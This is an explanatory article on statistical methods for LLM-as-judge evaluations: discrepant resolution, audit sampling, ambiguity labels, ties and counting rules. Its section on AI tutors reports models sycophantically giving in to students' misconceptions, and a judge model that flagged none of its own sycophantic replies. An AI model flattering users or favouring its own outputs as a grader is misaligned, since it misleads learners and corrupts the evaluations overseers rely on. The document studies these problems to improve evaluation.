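Lipman and Astles (1998) found in *Quantifying the Bias Associated with Use of Discrepant Analysis* that the bias is usually upward. Its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and the proportion of abnormal specimens, and the bias in sensitivity is largest when abnormal specimens are rare. The same should hold for rare failures in a model evaluation. If 20 of 1,000 responses truly fail and both judges miss ten of them, those ten are about 1% of the agreed passes but half of all failures.

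Resolving only the disputed cases can still bring an estimate closer to the truth. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, note that this always raises the apparent sensitivity and specificity, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The increase can correct an estimate that was too low, but it worsens one that was already too high.

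In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, the new test detects 95.6% of infections but appears to detect only 90% when measured against the old test. Perfect rulings on all the disputes would raise the measured rate to 98.6%, which is too high but closer to the true rate. In the running example, resolving the disputes makes the estimate worse. The self-judge's detection rate is 62.5% when measured against the cross-judge's verdicts, which is 7.5 points too low, and after resolution it is 14 points too high. An evaluator who has checked only the disputes can't know whether resolving them made the estimate better or worse.

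### The FDA's guidance and current practice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before manufacturers can sell them, rejected discrepant resolution after an expert meeting in 1998. The draft of its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. The final version followed in March 2007.

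The draft gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The new test and the old one disagree on nine patients, and a perfect third test agrees with the new one on eight of them. Using the third test only on those nine patients would make the new test appear to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%. Both tests miss the disease in the same six patients and report it in a seventh who doesn't have it, and these errors go unchecked because the tests agree.

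According to the guidance, flipping a coin to settle the disputes would improve the apparent agreement. In the running example, about 60 of the 120 disputes would go in each judge's favour, so each judge would match about 94% of the final labels. With a perfect resolver, the self-judge matches 95% and the cross-judge 93%, although their true accuracies are 90% and 88%. High agreement with resolved labels is therefore poor evidence that the judges or the resolver are accurate.

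The FDA recommends leaving the original table of results unchanged and reporting the agreement between the two tests with a confidence interval. Researchers who retest the disputed specimens can report those results separately.

Recent studies check only the disputed cases. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one. The main comparison used 1,482 fresh or briefly frozen swabs, and a smaller one used 240 archived swabs. Across both sets, the two tests gave 86 conflicting results. An independent laboratory ran a third test on those swabs without knowing the earlier results. The third test agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the established one in 31.

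Tai and colleagues published these numbers but did not use them to reclassify any specimens. They did not treat the third test as the truth because they had run it only on disputed specimens and it had its own design and sensitivity. For rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the panel reports as one target, the new test detected 172 of the 188 infections found by the established test in the main comparison, or 91.5%. Reclassifying the disputed specimens by the third test would have raised that to 174 of 177, or 98.3%. The new test's manufacturer funded the study, so there was probably an incentive to report the higher figure.

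*Multicenter Evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) likewise describes its extra tests without using them to recalculate performance. *Diagnostic Test Evaluation Methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference, notes that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended. It also mentions modified versions that retest some of the specimens on which the tests agreed, but says more research is needed on how well these remove the bias.

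### Auditing the agreed cases

Retesting agreed specimens is the most useful idea here for evaluators of language models. The evaluator draws a random sample of agreed cases, called an audit sample, checks it as carefully as the disputed cases, and scales the results up to all the agreed cases. The FDA's draft suggests the same design, applying a perfect reference to every disputed specimen and to a random sample of the agreed ones.

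For each of the four combinations of verdicts, let $N$ be the number of responses, $m$ the number that the evaluator checks and $f$ the number of those that truly fail. The estimated number of true failures is

$$F = \sum N \times \frac{f}{m},$$

summed over the four groups. The evaluator checks every dispute, so $m$ equals $N$ in the two disputed groups. A judge's detection rate is the part of the sum that comes from the groups it failed, divided by the whole sum. Hawkins and colleagues give this method along with formulas for its margin of error.

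In the running example, suppose the evaluator audits one in five agreed cases, which is 146 of the 730 agreed passes and 30 of the 150 agreed failures. If the sample matches the true proportions, 6 of the 146 passes should have failed and 4 of the 30 failures should have passed.

| Verdicts | Responses | Checked | Truly failing among those checked | Estimated true failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
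| Both judges fail | 150 | 30 | 26 | 130 |
| Only the self-judge fails | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the cross-judge fails | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Both judges pass | 730 | 146 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 296 | | 200 |

The self-judge's estimated detection rate is now $(130 + 10)/200 = 70\%$ and the cross-judge's is $(130 + 30)/200 = 80\%$. Both estimates are correct, and the evaluator has checked 296 responses instead of 1,000.

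A real sample would not match the proportions so neatly. Finding 6 failures among 146 agreed passes is compatible with about 14 to 63 failures among all 730. With the other figures held fixed, the self-judge's detection rate could be between 60% and 76%, a wide range that still excludes the 84% from the resolved labels. The total number of failures has a margin of error of about 27 either way, which is larger than the error of 10 that the audit would correct. An audit of this size is therefore more useful for showing what both judges miss than for improving the estimate of the failure rate.

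The agreed passes usually deserve most of the checking effort, because the group is large and each failure found in a sample suggests several more among the unchecked responses. Even if the evaluator checks 100 of the 730 agreed passes and finds no failures, the group could still contain about 22. To measure the false-alarm rates, the evaluator also needs a sample of the agreed failures.

Sampling can save a lot of work. In the example by Hawkins and colleagues, 200 checks in each of the four groups gave as precise an estimate of the new test's sensitivity as about 1,450 direct checks would have. But the FDA warns that the required sample is sometimes so large that checking everything would be simpler.

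The check should come from a program, a verified reference answer or a careful person, since a third model may share the judges' mistakes. The sampled cases can also serve as controls, mixed in with the disputed cases without being marked.

### What an audit found in a study of AI tutors

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a mistake. In each conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. Some students say that their notes agree with them, some beg not to be told they are wrong again, and some bring in advanced jargon that doesn't apply. The tutor's second reply passes if it still corrects the mistake and counts as sycophantic if it gives in.

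GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both tutors and judges, so every reply received one self-judgment and one cross-judgment. The judges disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 usable replies. Kasneci and Kasneci ruled on all 530 themselves, calling 520 sycophantic and passing the other 10.

They also audited 100 randomly chosen agreed cases. Two were unusable, and the other 98 were agreed passes. Ten of those 98 (10.2%) turned out to be sycophantic.

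Kasneci and Kasneci report an overall sycophancy rate of 14.1%. They replaced the judges' verdicts with their own wherever they had one, but did not extrapolate the audit's results to the agreed cases they hadn't checked. They passed ten disputed replies and overturned ten agreed passes, so the rate is the same as if they had counted every disputed reply as sycophantic without any human review.

Scaling up the audit changes the picture. The published totals imply that both judges flagged about 109 replies and both passed about 3,890. If 10.2% of those passes are sycophantic, they hide about 397 more cases, and the estimate becomes

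$$\frac{520 + 109 + 397}{4{,}529} \approx 23\%.$$

With only 98 audited cases, the true figure could be from about 19% to 29%. The calculation also assumes that the 109 agreed sycophantic verdicts are correct, since the audit included none of them. It depends on the reviewers' standard too, because a warm, hedged reply can be hard to tell from one that gives in. Still, even the low end of that range is well above 14.1%.

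Looking mainly at disputes also made GPT-5.2 seem almost as lenient towards Claude's replies as towards its own. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that GPT-5.2 is mainly a lenient judge in general, because it also missed 200 of the 210 sycophantic Claude replies that they had labelled by hand. But nearly all of those 210 came from the disputes, which exclude replies that both judges flagged. With the roughly 109 Claude replies that both judges flagged included, GPT-5.2 caught about 37% of Claude's known sycophantic replies and none of its own 322.

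That gap looks much more like self-preference. The kind of pressure doesn't fully explain it either. In the computer science conversations where the student pleaded for reassurance, each tutor gave 25 sycophantic replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged most of Claude's but none of its own. Claude's replies may have been more openly sycophantic and so easier to catch, so the counts alone don't show how much of the gap is self-preference.

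## When is a case ambiguous and not merely disputed?

A case is ambiguous if the grading criteria support more than one verdict, whether or not the judges disagree. If a response contains a wrong sum and one judge overlooks it, the case is disputed but not ambiguous. If the criteria ask for an answer that is both short and thorough, two judges may agree to pass a long one, even though a fail would be just as defensible.

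In the running example so far, every response has had one correct verdict. Suppose instead that 24 of the 120 disputed cases and 44 of the 880 agreed cases are ambiguous.

| | Judges agree | Judges disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 836 | 96 | 932 |
| Ambiguous | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Ambiguity is four times as common among the disputed cases as among the undisputed ones, but the judges agree on 44 of the 68 ambiguous cases. An evaluator who looks for ambiguity only among the disputes will miss those 44.

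### Agreeing where the criteria leave the answer open

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example with two answers to a question about getting to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one option and keeps to 12 words. The criteria reward all four things but don't rank them. Let $x_k$ be 1 if only A passes criterion $k$, −1 if only B passes it and 0 otherwise, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. A's lead is then

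$$L = \sum_k w_k x_k.$$

If A's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A leads by $0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$. If the weights are swapped, B leads by 0.40. Criteria that allow both weightings don't determine a winner.

To test whether judges notice this, Pan and colleagues switched off reasoning in six open-weight models and gave them the exact result on each of five criteria. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to answer "underdetermined". The prompt ruled out deciding by the majority of criteria.

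All six models made no errors on the 2,855 clear pairs, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 undetermined ones. The researchers then swapped the labels of the two responses. In 577 instances a model still chose the same response, which was always the one ahead on more criteria. Two judges that both favor the response ahead on more criteria would agree, but they would be following a rule that the criteria don't contain.

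Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a similar test, where three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. Real evaluations seldom include such an explicit rule. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared full responses under criteria with no rule for trade-offs, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 undetermined cases.

### Six reasons why a case resists a verdict

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They found five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeller's identity. These can produce similar-looking disagreements but often need different remedies. A slightly different division is useful for judging model responses.

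| Cause | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| One judge made a mistake | A response gives the wrong year for a treaty, and one judge passes it | Correct the verdict |
| The judges use different thresholds | A summary omits one minor point, and only one judge still considers it "complete" | Recalibrate: set the cut-off with examples and regrade |
| The criteria don't cover the case | The criteria require a source, and the response cites a real one that has since gone offline | Rewrite the criteria and regrade |
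| The question or response has two readings | A user asks for the "biggest" bank, and the response names the biggest by assets but not by market value | Label the case ambiguous, and reword the question for future tests |
| Information is missing | A response gives a clinic's opening hours, and nobody has a record of them | Find the information, or label the case ambiguous if that is impossible |
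| Informed people differ | A response recommends monitoring a slow-growing tumour, and some specialists would operate | Label the case ambiguous and record both positions |

Any new rule or cut-off has to apply to all the responses, including those the judges agreed on. Otherwise the judges would hold the disputed cases to a different standard from the rest.

Rewriting the criteria can't remove every borderline case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is fuzzy. The paper's example is an OpenAI rubric for political bias that uses the term "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions understand differently. A definition can settle which meaning applies, but some viewpoints will still fall near the boundary.

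### Finding the cause

Asking the judges what the response contains, separately from whether it passes, can help identify why they disagree. If they disagree about the contents, one of them has probably made a mistake. If they agree about the contents but not the verdict, the problem is more likely to be the criteria or their thresholds.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found the second pattern in essays from the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three judge models all noted that a candidate had failed to name a particular legal provision. One examiner put the answer in a low band, the other two put it in a high band, and the models put it in the middle. The marking regulations didn't cover this kind of omission, and the raters split in the same way on two similar cases. If one examiner's marks had been used as the reference, the models' accuracy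 would have depended on an arbitrary choice of examiner.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same separation on a much larger scale. It had 21 judge models choose between pairs of responses and compare them on 87 individual qualities, such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 of the judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 chose one answer as more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent comparisons chose the other as more insightful. They evidently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

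Across all such pairs, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. But they agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where evidence can often show which judge is right. Some of these disagreements are ordinary mistakes, so Cao and colleagues warn that disagreement alone doesn't make a question subjective.

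People can also sort their own disagreements into errors and valid differences. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and identified cases where different answers were both right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but valid interpretations.

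The mix of causes will vary with the task. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studied how people label the unstated connection between two pieces of text, such as cause and effect. It attributed 31% of the disagreements to inherent ambiguity and 11% to error. Some of the others arose because annotators saw only one or two sentences of context on each side, and a longer extract might have resolved them.

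### Forced choice and rating indeterminacy

Most evaluations make raters pick one rating even when they consider two acceptable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the choice of a judge model. Rating indeterminacy is their term for cases where a rater considers more than one rating reasonable. They compared forced choice with "response sets", in which the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply.

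Their probabilistic model explains what forced choice loses. For pass-or-fail grading, let $f$ be the share of raters who accept only "fail" and $b$ the share who accept both verdicts. If a share $r$ of the second group picks "fail" when forced to choose, the share of fail verdicts is

$$f + rb,$$

but the share of raters who consider "fail" acceptable is $f + b$.

Suppose half the raters accept only "fail" for one response and the other half accept only "pass". For a second response, 20% accept only "fail", 20% accept only "pass" and 60% accept both, with half of those choosing "fail" when forced. Both responses get 50% fail verdicts, but 50% of raters consider "fail" acceptable for the first and 80% for the second. Collecting more forced choices would not reveal this difference. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets, meaning the verdicts each rater accepts, can be recovered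 only if the task has an instruction for every case where a rater accepts more than one verdict, such as choosing "maybe" whenever both are reasonable.

Forcing a choice between labels can change which judge looks best. Suppose people think each of 100 borderline comments could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic, but choose "not toxic" when forced. Judge A accepts only "not toxic", so it matches them every time. Judge B accepts both labels but chooses "toxic" when forced, so it never matches them. B is still the better judge for a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic.

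Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in use than judges selected by response sets. In a toxicity-rating example from an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, Mistral Small was the most consistent with people's decisions about which comments to filter but ranked seventh by forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement, but its consistency was 30% worse than Mistral Small's.

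The human response sets in these experiments are simulated, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied how often a person who had chosen the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in the models. For fluency ratings, that range was about 10% to 53%. The experiments therefore show that reversals would happen under plausible assumptions, but how often they happen with real raters remains open. An evaluator can measure how often people would accept both verdicts by having them rate some items twice, once with a forced choice and once with a response set. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as full response sets did.

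### When the reference labels hide a disagreement

Evaluators often combine several people's ratings into one reference label, such as the median. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that this can make a judge seem as good as people, or better, on items where people disagree. They re-analysed three software-engineering benchmarks. In one, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. Their ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale for half of the messages.

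The table shows agreement on those contested messages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.63 |
| The six people with one another | 0.40 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's score of 0.63 was only slightly above the fairer human figure of 0.57, and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing it with 0.40 makes the lead look much larger, because a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than another individual.

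The choice of items can also mislead. GPT-4 Turbo kept a large lead on contested code summaries even after this correction, but those summaries counted as contested because the same raters had disagreed about them, so the raters' agreement was bound to be low. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to pick the contested summaries, the person led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo on the same summaries.

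Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline, although the difference was not significant on the smallest benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently score better.

Disagreement among people doesn't fully explain why model judges differ from them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models and three people rate the same answers to cultural questions. On a criterion that raters could verify, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people. On two subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high. The models' own preferences added to the disagreement already present among the people.

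Evaluators should therefore keep each person's rating and check the items on which people split before counting a judge's verdict on them as an error. A reference can also list several acceptable labels. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well models classify the way a court decision treats an earlier case. Of its 239 examples, 46 had more than one label that a reasonable expert would accept, such as "criticized" and "questioned", and any of those labels counted as correct.

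### What happened when one study added a verdict

Adding a verdict category creates new boundaries for graders to disagree about. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each part separately, for example as correctly answered or correctly left unanswered. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 28, with a kappa of 0.89.

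Both disagreements were about correct answers that included an extra claim the material didn't support. Mohammadi added a verdict for such answers and labelled 30 new parts. Agreement fell to 18 of 30, with a kappa of 0.45. He then sorted the twelve disagreements by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi made an error about a refusal | 4 | Correct the hand label |
| Mohammadi missed an added claim | 1 | Correct the hand label |
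| The judge missed an added claim | 3 | Correct the judge's verdict |
| The case was borderline | 4 | Write a rule for the boundary |

Only a third of the disagreements were borderline, and the new verdict doesn't explain the whole fall in agreement. Without the four errors about refusals, agreement would have been 22 of 30. The two rounds also used different responses. The earlier kappa was probably inflated, since the judge and Mohammadi could both call an answer correct without deciding whether its extra claim mattered.

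The borderline cases involved advice, emphasis and strengthened wording, so Mohammadi wrote rules for them. Advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning doesn't count, but dropping a qualifier does, as when "may" becomes "will". In a third round with these rules, kappa was 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the verdict was still hard to apply after two revisions. These figures don't measure how much the rules helped, because the third sample came from models with stricter instructions, whose remaining errors were subtler.

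### Defining and testing an ambiguity label

An "ambiguous" label needs at least as much testing, because graders will be tempted to use it for anything difficult. Under a workable definition, the grader must either write down two reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts or name the missing information that would settle the case. A grader who can do neither should enter "undecided", and another person should look at the case. Refusals and unreadable verdicts need their own labels. Mohammadi kept refusals separate because a model that refused more often would otherwise have seemed more careful.

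Before using the label, the evaluator can test it in a pilot:

1. Collect some clear passes, some clear failures and some cases with two documented readings, and mix them with ordinary responses.
2. Have two people label everything independently, without seeing the judges' verdicts.
3. Sort their disagreements by cause, and write a rule for each kind of borderline case.
4. Repeat the test on new responses, then fix the definition.

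Clear cases make it possible to detect a grader who calls everything ambiguous. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, such a grader would have mislabeled all 2,855 clear pairs.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether the pilot worked. Suppose two people label 100 cases. They both call 4 cases ambiguous, disagree about whether another 12 are ambiguous, and give the same pass or fail verdict on the other 84. They agree on 88% of the cases. But they use the ambiguous label 20 times between them, and only 8 of those uses match, so their agreement on that label is 40%. Mohammadi recommends reporting agreement for each category and repeating the hand check after any change to the criteria or the judge.

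If people still disagree about the label after a few rounds, the evaluator should drop the label and record both readings in a comment, because a label that depends on who applies it wouldn't settle the dispute.

### Ties

In comparisons, a tie can mean that the responses are equally good, that each is better in a different way, or that the judge couldn't decide. Some evaluators also record a tie when the judge's choice changes with the order of the responses. Only the second kind of tie is ambiguous in the sense used here, and only when there is no rule for weighing the advantages. Pan and colleagues distinguished "equal" from "underdetermined" for this reason. An inconsistent choice may be noise and is best recorded separately.

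The rating scale can also cause ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score responses one at a time and found that the scores bunched near the top. When this happens, two responses of different quality often get the same score. A finer scale or a direct comparison might separate them, so these ties are weak evidence of ambiguity.

Judges may also avoid ties where people are divided. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions without a consensus answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models were usually neutral when they answered such questions of taste directly, but their rate of neutral verdicts was 72 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two answers taking opposite sides. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the judges had to assess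 qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and one answer may have been better written.

The number of ties depended heavily on the judge. After reading debates on questions from the whole collection, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie 8% to 11% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 62% to 65% of the time, whichever model had supplied the arguments. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o often took a side unless the prompt offered a neutral option. An evaluator who wants judges to report ambiguity therefore has to offer a neutral option, but shouldn't treat a judge's tie rate as the share of questions that are ambiguous.

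### Keeping inconvenient results out of the category

An evaluator can lower a model's reported failure rate by labelling some of its failures ambiguous. Suppose two candidate models each give 1,000 responses, 200 of which are failures. If a reviewer relabels 40 of one model's failures as ambiguous and only 10 of the other's, their reported failure rates become 16% and 19%. The reviewer needn't be dishonest, since it is easy to look harder for a charitable reading when a favoured model has failed.

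The main safeguard is to fix the definition of an ambiguous case before anyone sees the candidates' results. Demir and Canbaz left out citations on which reasonable legal experts might disagree, as marked in a 2018 study that predates the models they tested. If a new kind of borderline case turns up during grading, the evaluator can still add a rule, but should record the change and apply it to every candidate.

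The people who label cases as ambiguous should not know which candidate wrote the response or whether the judges passed it. They should also check the agreed cases in the audit sample for ambiguity, including agreed passes. If they check only failures, the label can only improve a candidate's score.

The evaluator should report each candidate's share of ambiguous cases and who or what labeled them, because the grader can affect the result as much as the candidate does. In Mohammadi's study, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge raised the measured rate of added claims in the same responses from 2% to 17%. A difference between candidates may still be genuine, because a model that hedges a lot will write more responses with two readings. To check, a second person can relabel a random sample of each candidate's failures and ambiguous cases without seeing the original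 labels.

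## How should disputed and ambiguous cases be counted?

Some cases may have no clear verdict even after a resolver has ruled, and many evaluators never resolve disputes at all. Evaluators still need a rule for counting these cases when they publish a failure rate, and the rule they choose can change that rate by more than the difference between two competing models' rates.

### Four counts from the same verdicts

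In the running example, both judges failed 150 responses, both passed 730, and they disagreed on 120. Before resolving any disputes, the evaluator can calculate four failure rates from these verdicts. The last column shows what would have to be true of the disputed responses for each rate to be right, assuming the agreed verdicts are correct.

| What the evaluator does with the 120 disputes | Calculation | Failure rate | Assumption |
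|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 150 / 880 | 17.0% | They fail as often as the agreed responses |
| Counts them as passes | 150 / 1,000 | 15.0% | None of them fails |
| Counts each as half a failure | 210 / 1,000 | 21.0% | Half of them fail |
| Counts them as failures | 270 / 1,000 | 27.0% | All of them fail |

None of the assumptions holds here. By the true labels, 40 of the 120 disputed responses (33%) fail, compared with 18% of the agreed ones. Counting each dispute as half a failure comes closest to the true failure rate of 20%, but this only averages the two judges' rates of 18% and 24%, because each disputed response has one pass and one fail. If both judges were too lenient, the average would also be too low.

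Leaving out disputed cases removes the responses that are hardest to judge, so it isn't neutral. In the product-description study by Scarinci and colleagues, the majority verdict matched the final label on only 65.1% of products where fewer than half of the judges gave the same answer, compared with 98.8% where more than 85% agreed.

Omitting disputed cases can also favour one model over another. Suppose two models each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and the two judges never dispute a good response. The first model's failures are obvious, so both judges catch 180 and disagree on 20. The second model's failures are subtle, so both judges catch 100 and disagree on 100. If the disputed responses are omitted, the first model's failure rate is 180/980, or 18.4%, and the second's is 100/900, or 11.1%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) similarly warns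 that letting an unsure judge abstain biases the result if abstentions are related to how well the candidate performs.

### When the resolver returns "ambiguous"

Suppose a resolver rules on the 120 disputes and returns 30 fails, 60 passes and 30 ambiguous cases. The evaluator then has 180 definite failures, or 210 if all the ambiguous cases are failures, so the failure rate is between 18.0% and 21.0%. Leaving out the ambiguous cases hides this uncertainty by giving a single rate of 180/970, or 18.6%.

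Medical standards support reporting the range. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the estimates. As one option, it suggests calculating a test's performance twice, counting the equivocal results once as positive and once as negative. Under STARD, a checklist for reports on diagnostic accuracy, authors should explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data. Scarinci and colleagues similarly gave their 3.0% error rate an upper bound of 4.5%, because the expert who checked 400 of their accepted labels was unsure about 6 of them.

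This range covers only the different ways of counting the ambiguous cases, so it is not a confidence interval. A different set of 1,000 questions would also have given a different result. That adds about 2.5 points at each end, so the full range is roughly 15.6% to 23.5%. Any ambiguous cases among the agreed verdicts would widen it further.

### Ranking two models by their ranges

If two models' ranges don't overlap, their ranking doesn't depend on how the evaluator counts the ambiguous cases. A second model with 230 failures and 20 ambiguous cases has a range of 23.0% to 25.0%, so it fails more often than the first model under any counting rule. Chance could still explain the gap if the test is small.

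Models can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a rival has 200 failures and 40 ambiguous cases, giving it a range of 20.0% to 24.0%. Thirty of those cases are on the same 30 questions as the first model's ambiguous cases, and both models answered each of those questions in the same way. Any reading of a question that fails one response also fails the other, so these 30 cases don't affect the gap between the models. The rival has 20 more definite failures and 10 other ambiguous cases, so it is 2 to 3 percentage points behind.

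This works only if the paired responses would get the same verdict. If a question asks for the "biggest" bank and one model names the biggest by assets while the other names the biggest by market value, each model is right under a different reading. So the evaluator has to compare the ambiguous responses question by question.

### A leaderboard that depends on the rule

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) shows how wide such ranges can be. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A program compared each answer with the reference, allowing small differences in wording. On three of the four question types, the answers were also graded by a judge model, phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to any of the twelve. Only the program's verdict counted on the fourth type, yes-or-no questions.

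The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models. The last column is calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Model | Program | Judge | Either accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 88.7% | 98.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 69.5% |

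The third column of figures counts every dispute between the program and the judge as a pass, and the fourth counts them all as failures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked last by the program's verdicts and seventh by the judge's, but tied for first when disputes counted as passes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth by the program's verdicts and first by the judge's. Across all twelve models, the program's and judge's rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with so few models.

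Either grader could be wrong, since the program could reject a correct sum because the currency symbol was missing, and the judge could accept an incorrect sum. Pall also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 874 of the answers, then ruled personally on 174 cases where Gemini and phi4-mini disagreed. These rulings matched Gemini 57% of the time and phi4-mini 43%, so always following either judge would have left many errors.

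The intended use can settle which rule to apply. If another program will read the model's output and needs an exact format, a correct sum in the wrong format is a failure. If a person will read it, counting that sum as a failure is too strict. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores. Each of the four models in the table comes first or ties for first in at least one column, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could present any of them as the winner.

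### Invalid verdicts

A missing or unreadable verdict is a failure of the judge, so it isn't evidence of whether the candidate's response is good. An empty response, however, comes from the candidate, and most evaluators would reasonably count it as a failure.

Voting rules can turn missing verdicts into passes or fails without anyone noticing. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the requested format. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

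Under the majority rule, feedback counted as valid only if at least 8 of the 14 judges accepted it, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. The worst estimate among the six models was off by 14.8 percentage points. The researchers then repaired many of the verdicts, for example by treating "incorrect" as "invalid". This reduced the share of missing verdicts to 3.5% and the worst error to 4.8 points.

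They also tried a veto rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges called it invalid, so a missing verdict effectively counted as acceptance. The worst error after repair was 2.8 points, and the repairs made little difference. The veto was robust partly because most of the feedback was valid, so counting missing verdicts this way was usually right. It could do badly on a test that most responses fail. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the labels for the same six models, so 2.8 points may understate the error on other models.

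When a judge returns no valid verdict, an evaluator with two judges can first repeat the call with the same prompt. If the verdict is still invalid, the response can go to the resolver along with the disputes. The evaluator should report any remaining cases separately and widen the range of possible scores to include them. In *SciIntBench*, 4.9% of responses lacked a valid verdict from at least one of the two judges. Counting them all as passes and then all as failures would give a range almost five points wide before any disputes are included.

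If a judge refuses to grade answers about medicines or computer security and the evaluator drops those cases as invalid, the test will no longer cover those subjects, and the candidate may be unusually good or bad at them.

### Correcting a judge's failure rate

If the evaluator knows how often a judge errs, a formula can correct its failure rate without resolving any individual case. Let $t$ be the true failure rate, $D$ the judge's detection rate and $F$ its false-alarm rate. The judge fails a share $D$ of the bad responses and a share $F$ of the good ones, so it reports a failure rate of

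$$r = tD + (1-t)F = F + t(D-F).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$t = \frac{r - F}{D - F}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, the self-judge reports 18% failures, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The cross-judge reports 24%, with rates of 80% and 10%. The correction gives

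$$\frac{0.18 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.20.$$

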